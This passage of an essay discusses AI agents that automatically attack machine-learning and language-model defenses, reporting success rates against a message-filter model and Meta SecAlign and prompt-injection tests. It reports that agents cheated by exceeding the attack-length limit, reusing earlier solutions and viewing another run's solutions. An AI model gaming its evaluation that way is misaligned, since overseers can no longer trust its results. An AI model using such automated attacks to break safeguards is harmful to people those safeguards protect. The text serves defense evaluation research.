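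The scores rose quickly. In the conference version from July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real-world defenses and a combination of agents broke 37%. The same combination broke 87% of 24 defenses that Google researchers had rewritten as clean teaching exercises. The difference suggests that messy research code was a bigger obstacle than the attacks. These models are now several generations old, and the project's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no attacker newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Current agents could therefore likely break well over 37% of the real-world defenses.

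The agents in the March 2025 version cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. At the higher price, attacking all 211 diverse defenses that have public code would cost less than $800. Money is therefore not the main barrier to re-testing them, but someone would first have to get the code to run.

In *Claudini* (March 2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had agents design new algorithms for attacking language models, rather than attack one defense at a time. The agents began with more than 30 published methods and their results. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, wrote a new method, ran it with a fixed amount of computation and used the outcome to plan the next one.

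| Target | Best earlier method | Best method designed by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that filters messages | 47.5% | 80% |
| Meta SecAlign, 70 billion parameters | 82% | 100% |

These attack success rates come from the current version of *Claudini* (2026). An earlier abstract by Panfilov and colleagues gave 40% for the filter model, compared with at most 10% for existing methods. The first row of the table covers 40 harmful requests, and the second covers 50 ordinary instructions in which injected text had to make the model print "Hacked". Making a model print a word is easier than making an agent take an action, and the attacker had full access to the weights.

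The second row changes the survival rate little. The best earlier method already succeeded 82% of the time, so Meta SecAlign would have failed all three criteria even without the agents' methods. The filter model is a stronger case, because the new methods raised the success rate from about half to a large majority. The agents used three unrelated models to develop the methods later used on Meta SecAlign, so one search can produce an attack for many defenses.

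The agents mostly combined parts of existing attacks and adjusted their settings. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse when it had only one older attack to start from, even though it could search the internet. A defense that fails in an unfamiliar way might therefore survive this kind of test even if a human expert could break it.

Agents also cheated. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began lengthening the attack text beyond the limit and starting from earlier solutions, which improved its training score but didn't help on new requests. Another agent looked at the solutions of a run that shared its computers. The researchers caught the cheating with separate test cases and by watching the runs, and someone re-testing a defense would need similar checks on the threat model.

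*Claudini* argues that automated attacks of this kind should be the minimum test for any new defense. Some developers already run extensive adaptive tests on their own defenses. *RATION* (2026), which presents another agent defense, tests it against one fixed attack designed with knowledge of the defense and two attacks that revise their text over up to 200 runs per task.

If such tests become standard, the gap between reported and re-tested robustness should shrink, as it did when developers adopted AutoAttack. Weak defenses would fail before publication, so a larger share of published ones would survive re-testing. The old base rates would then be too pessimistic for papers that include a strong automated test, though developers could also start tuning their defenses against it. Outside groups could reduce the selection problem by running agents on every defense with usable code and publishing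 all the results. They would still have to find out whether each failed attack meant that the defense was robust or that the agent had not got the code to work.
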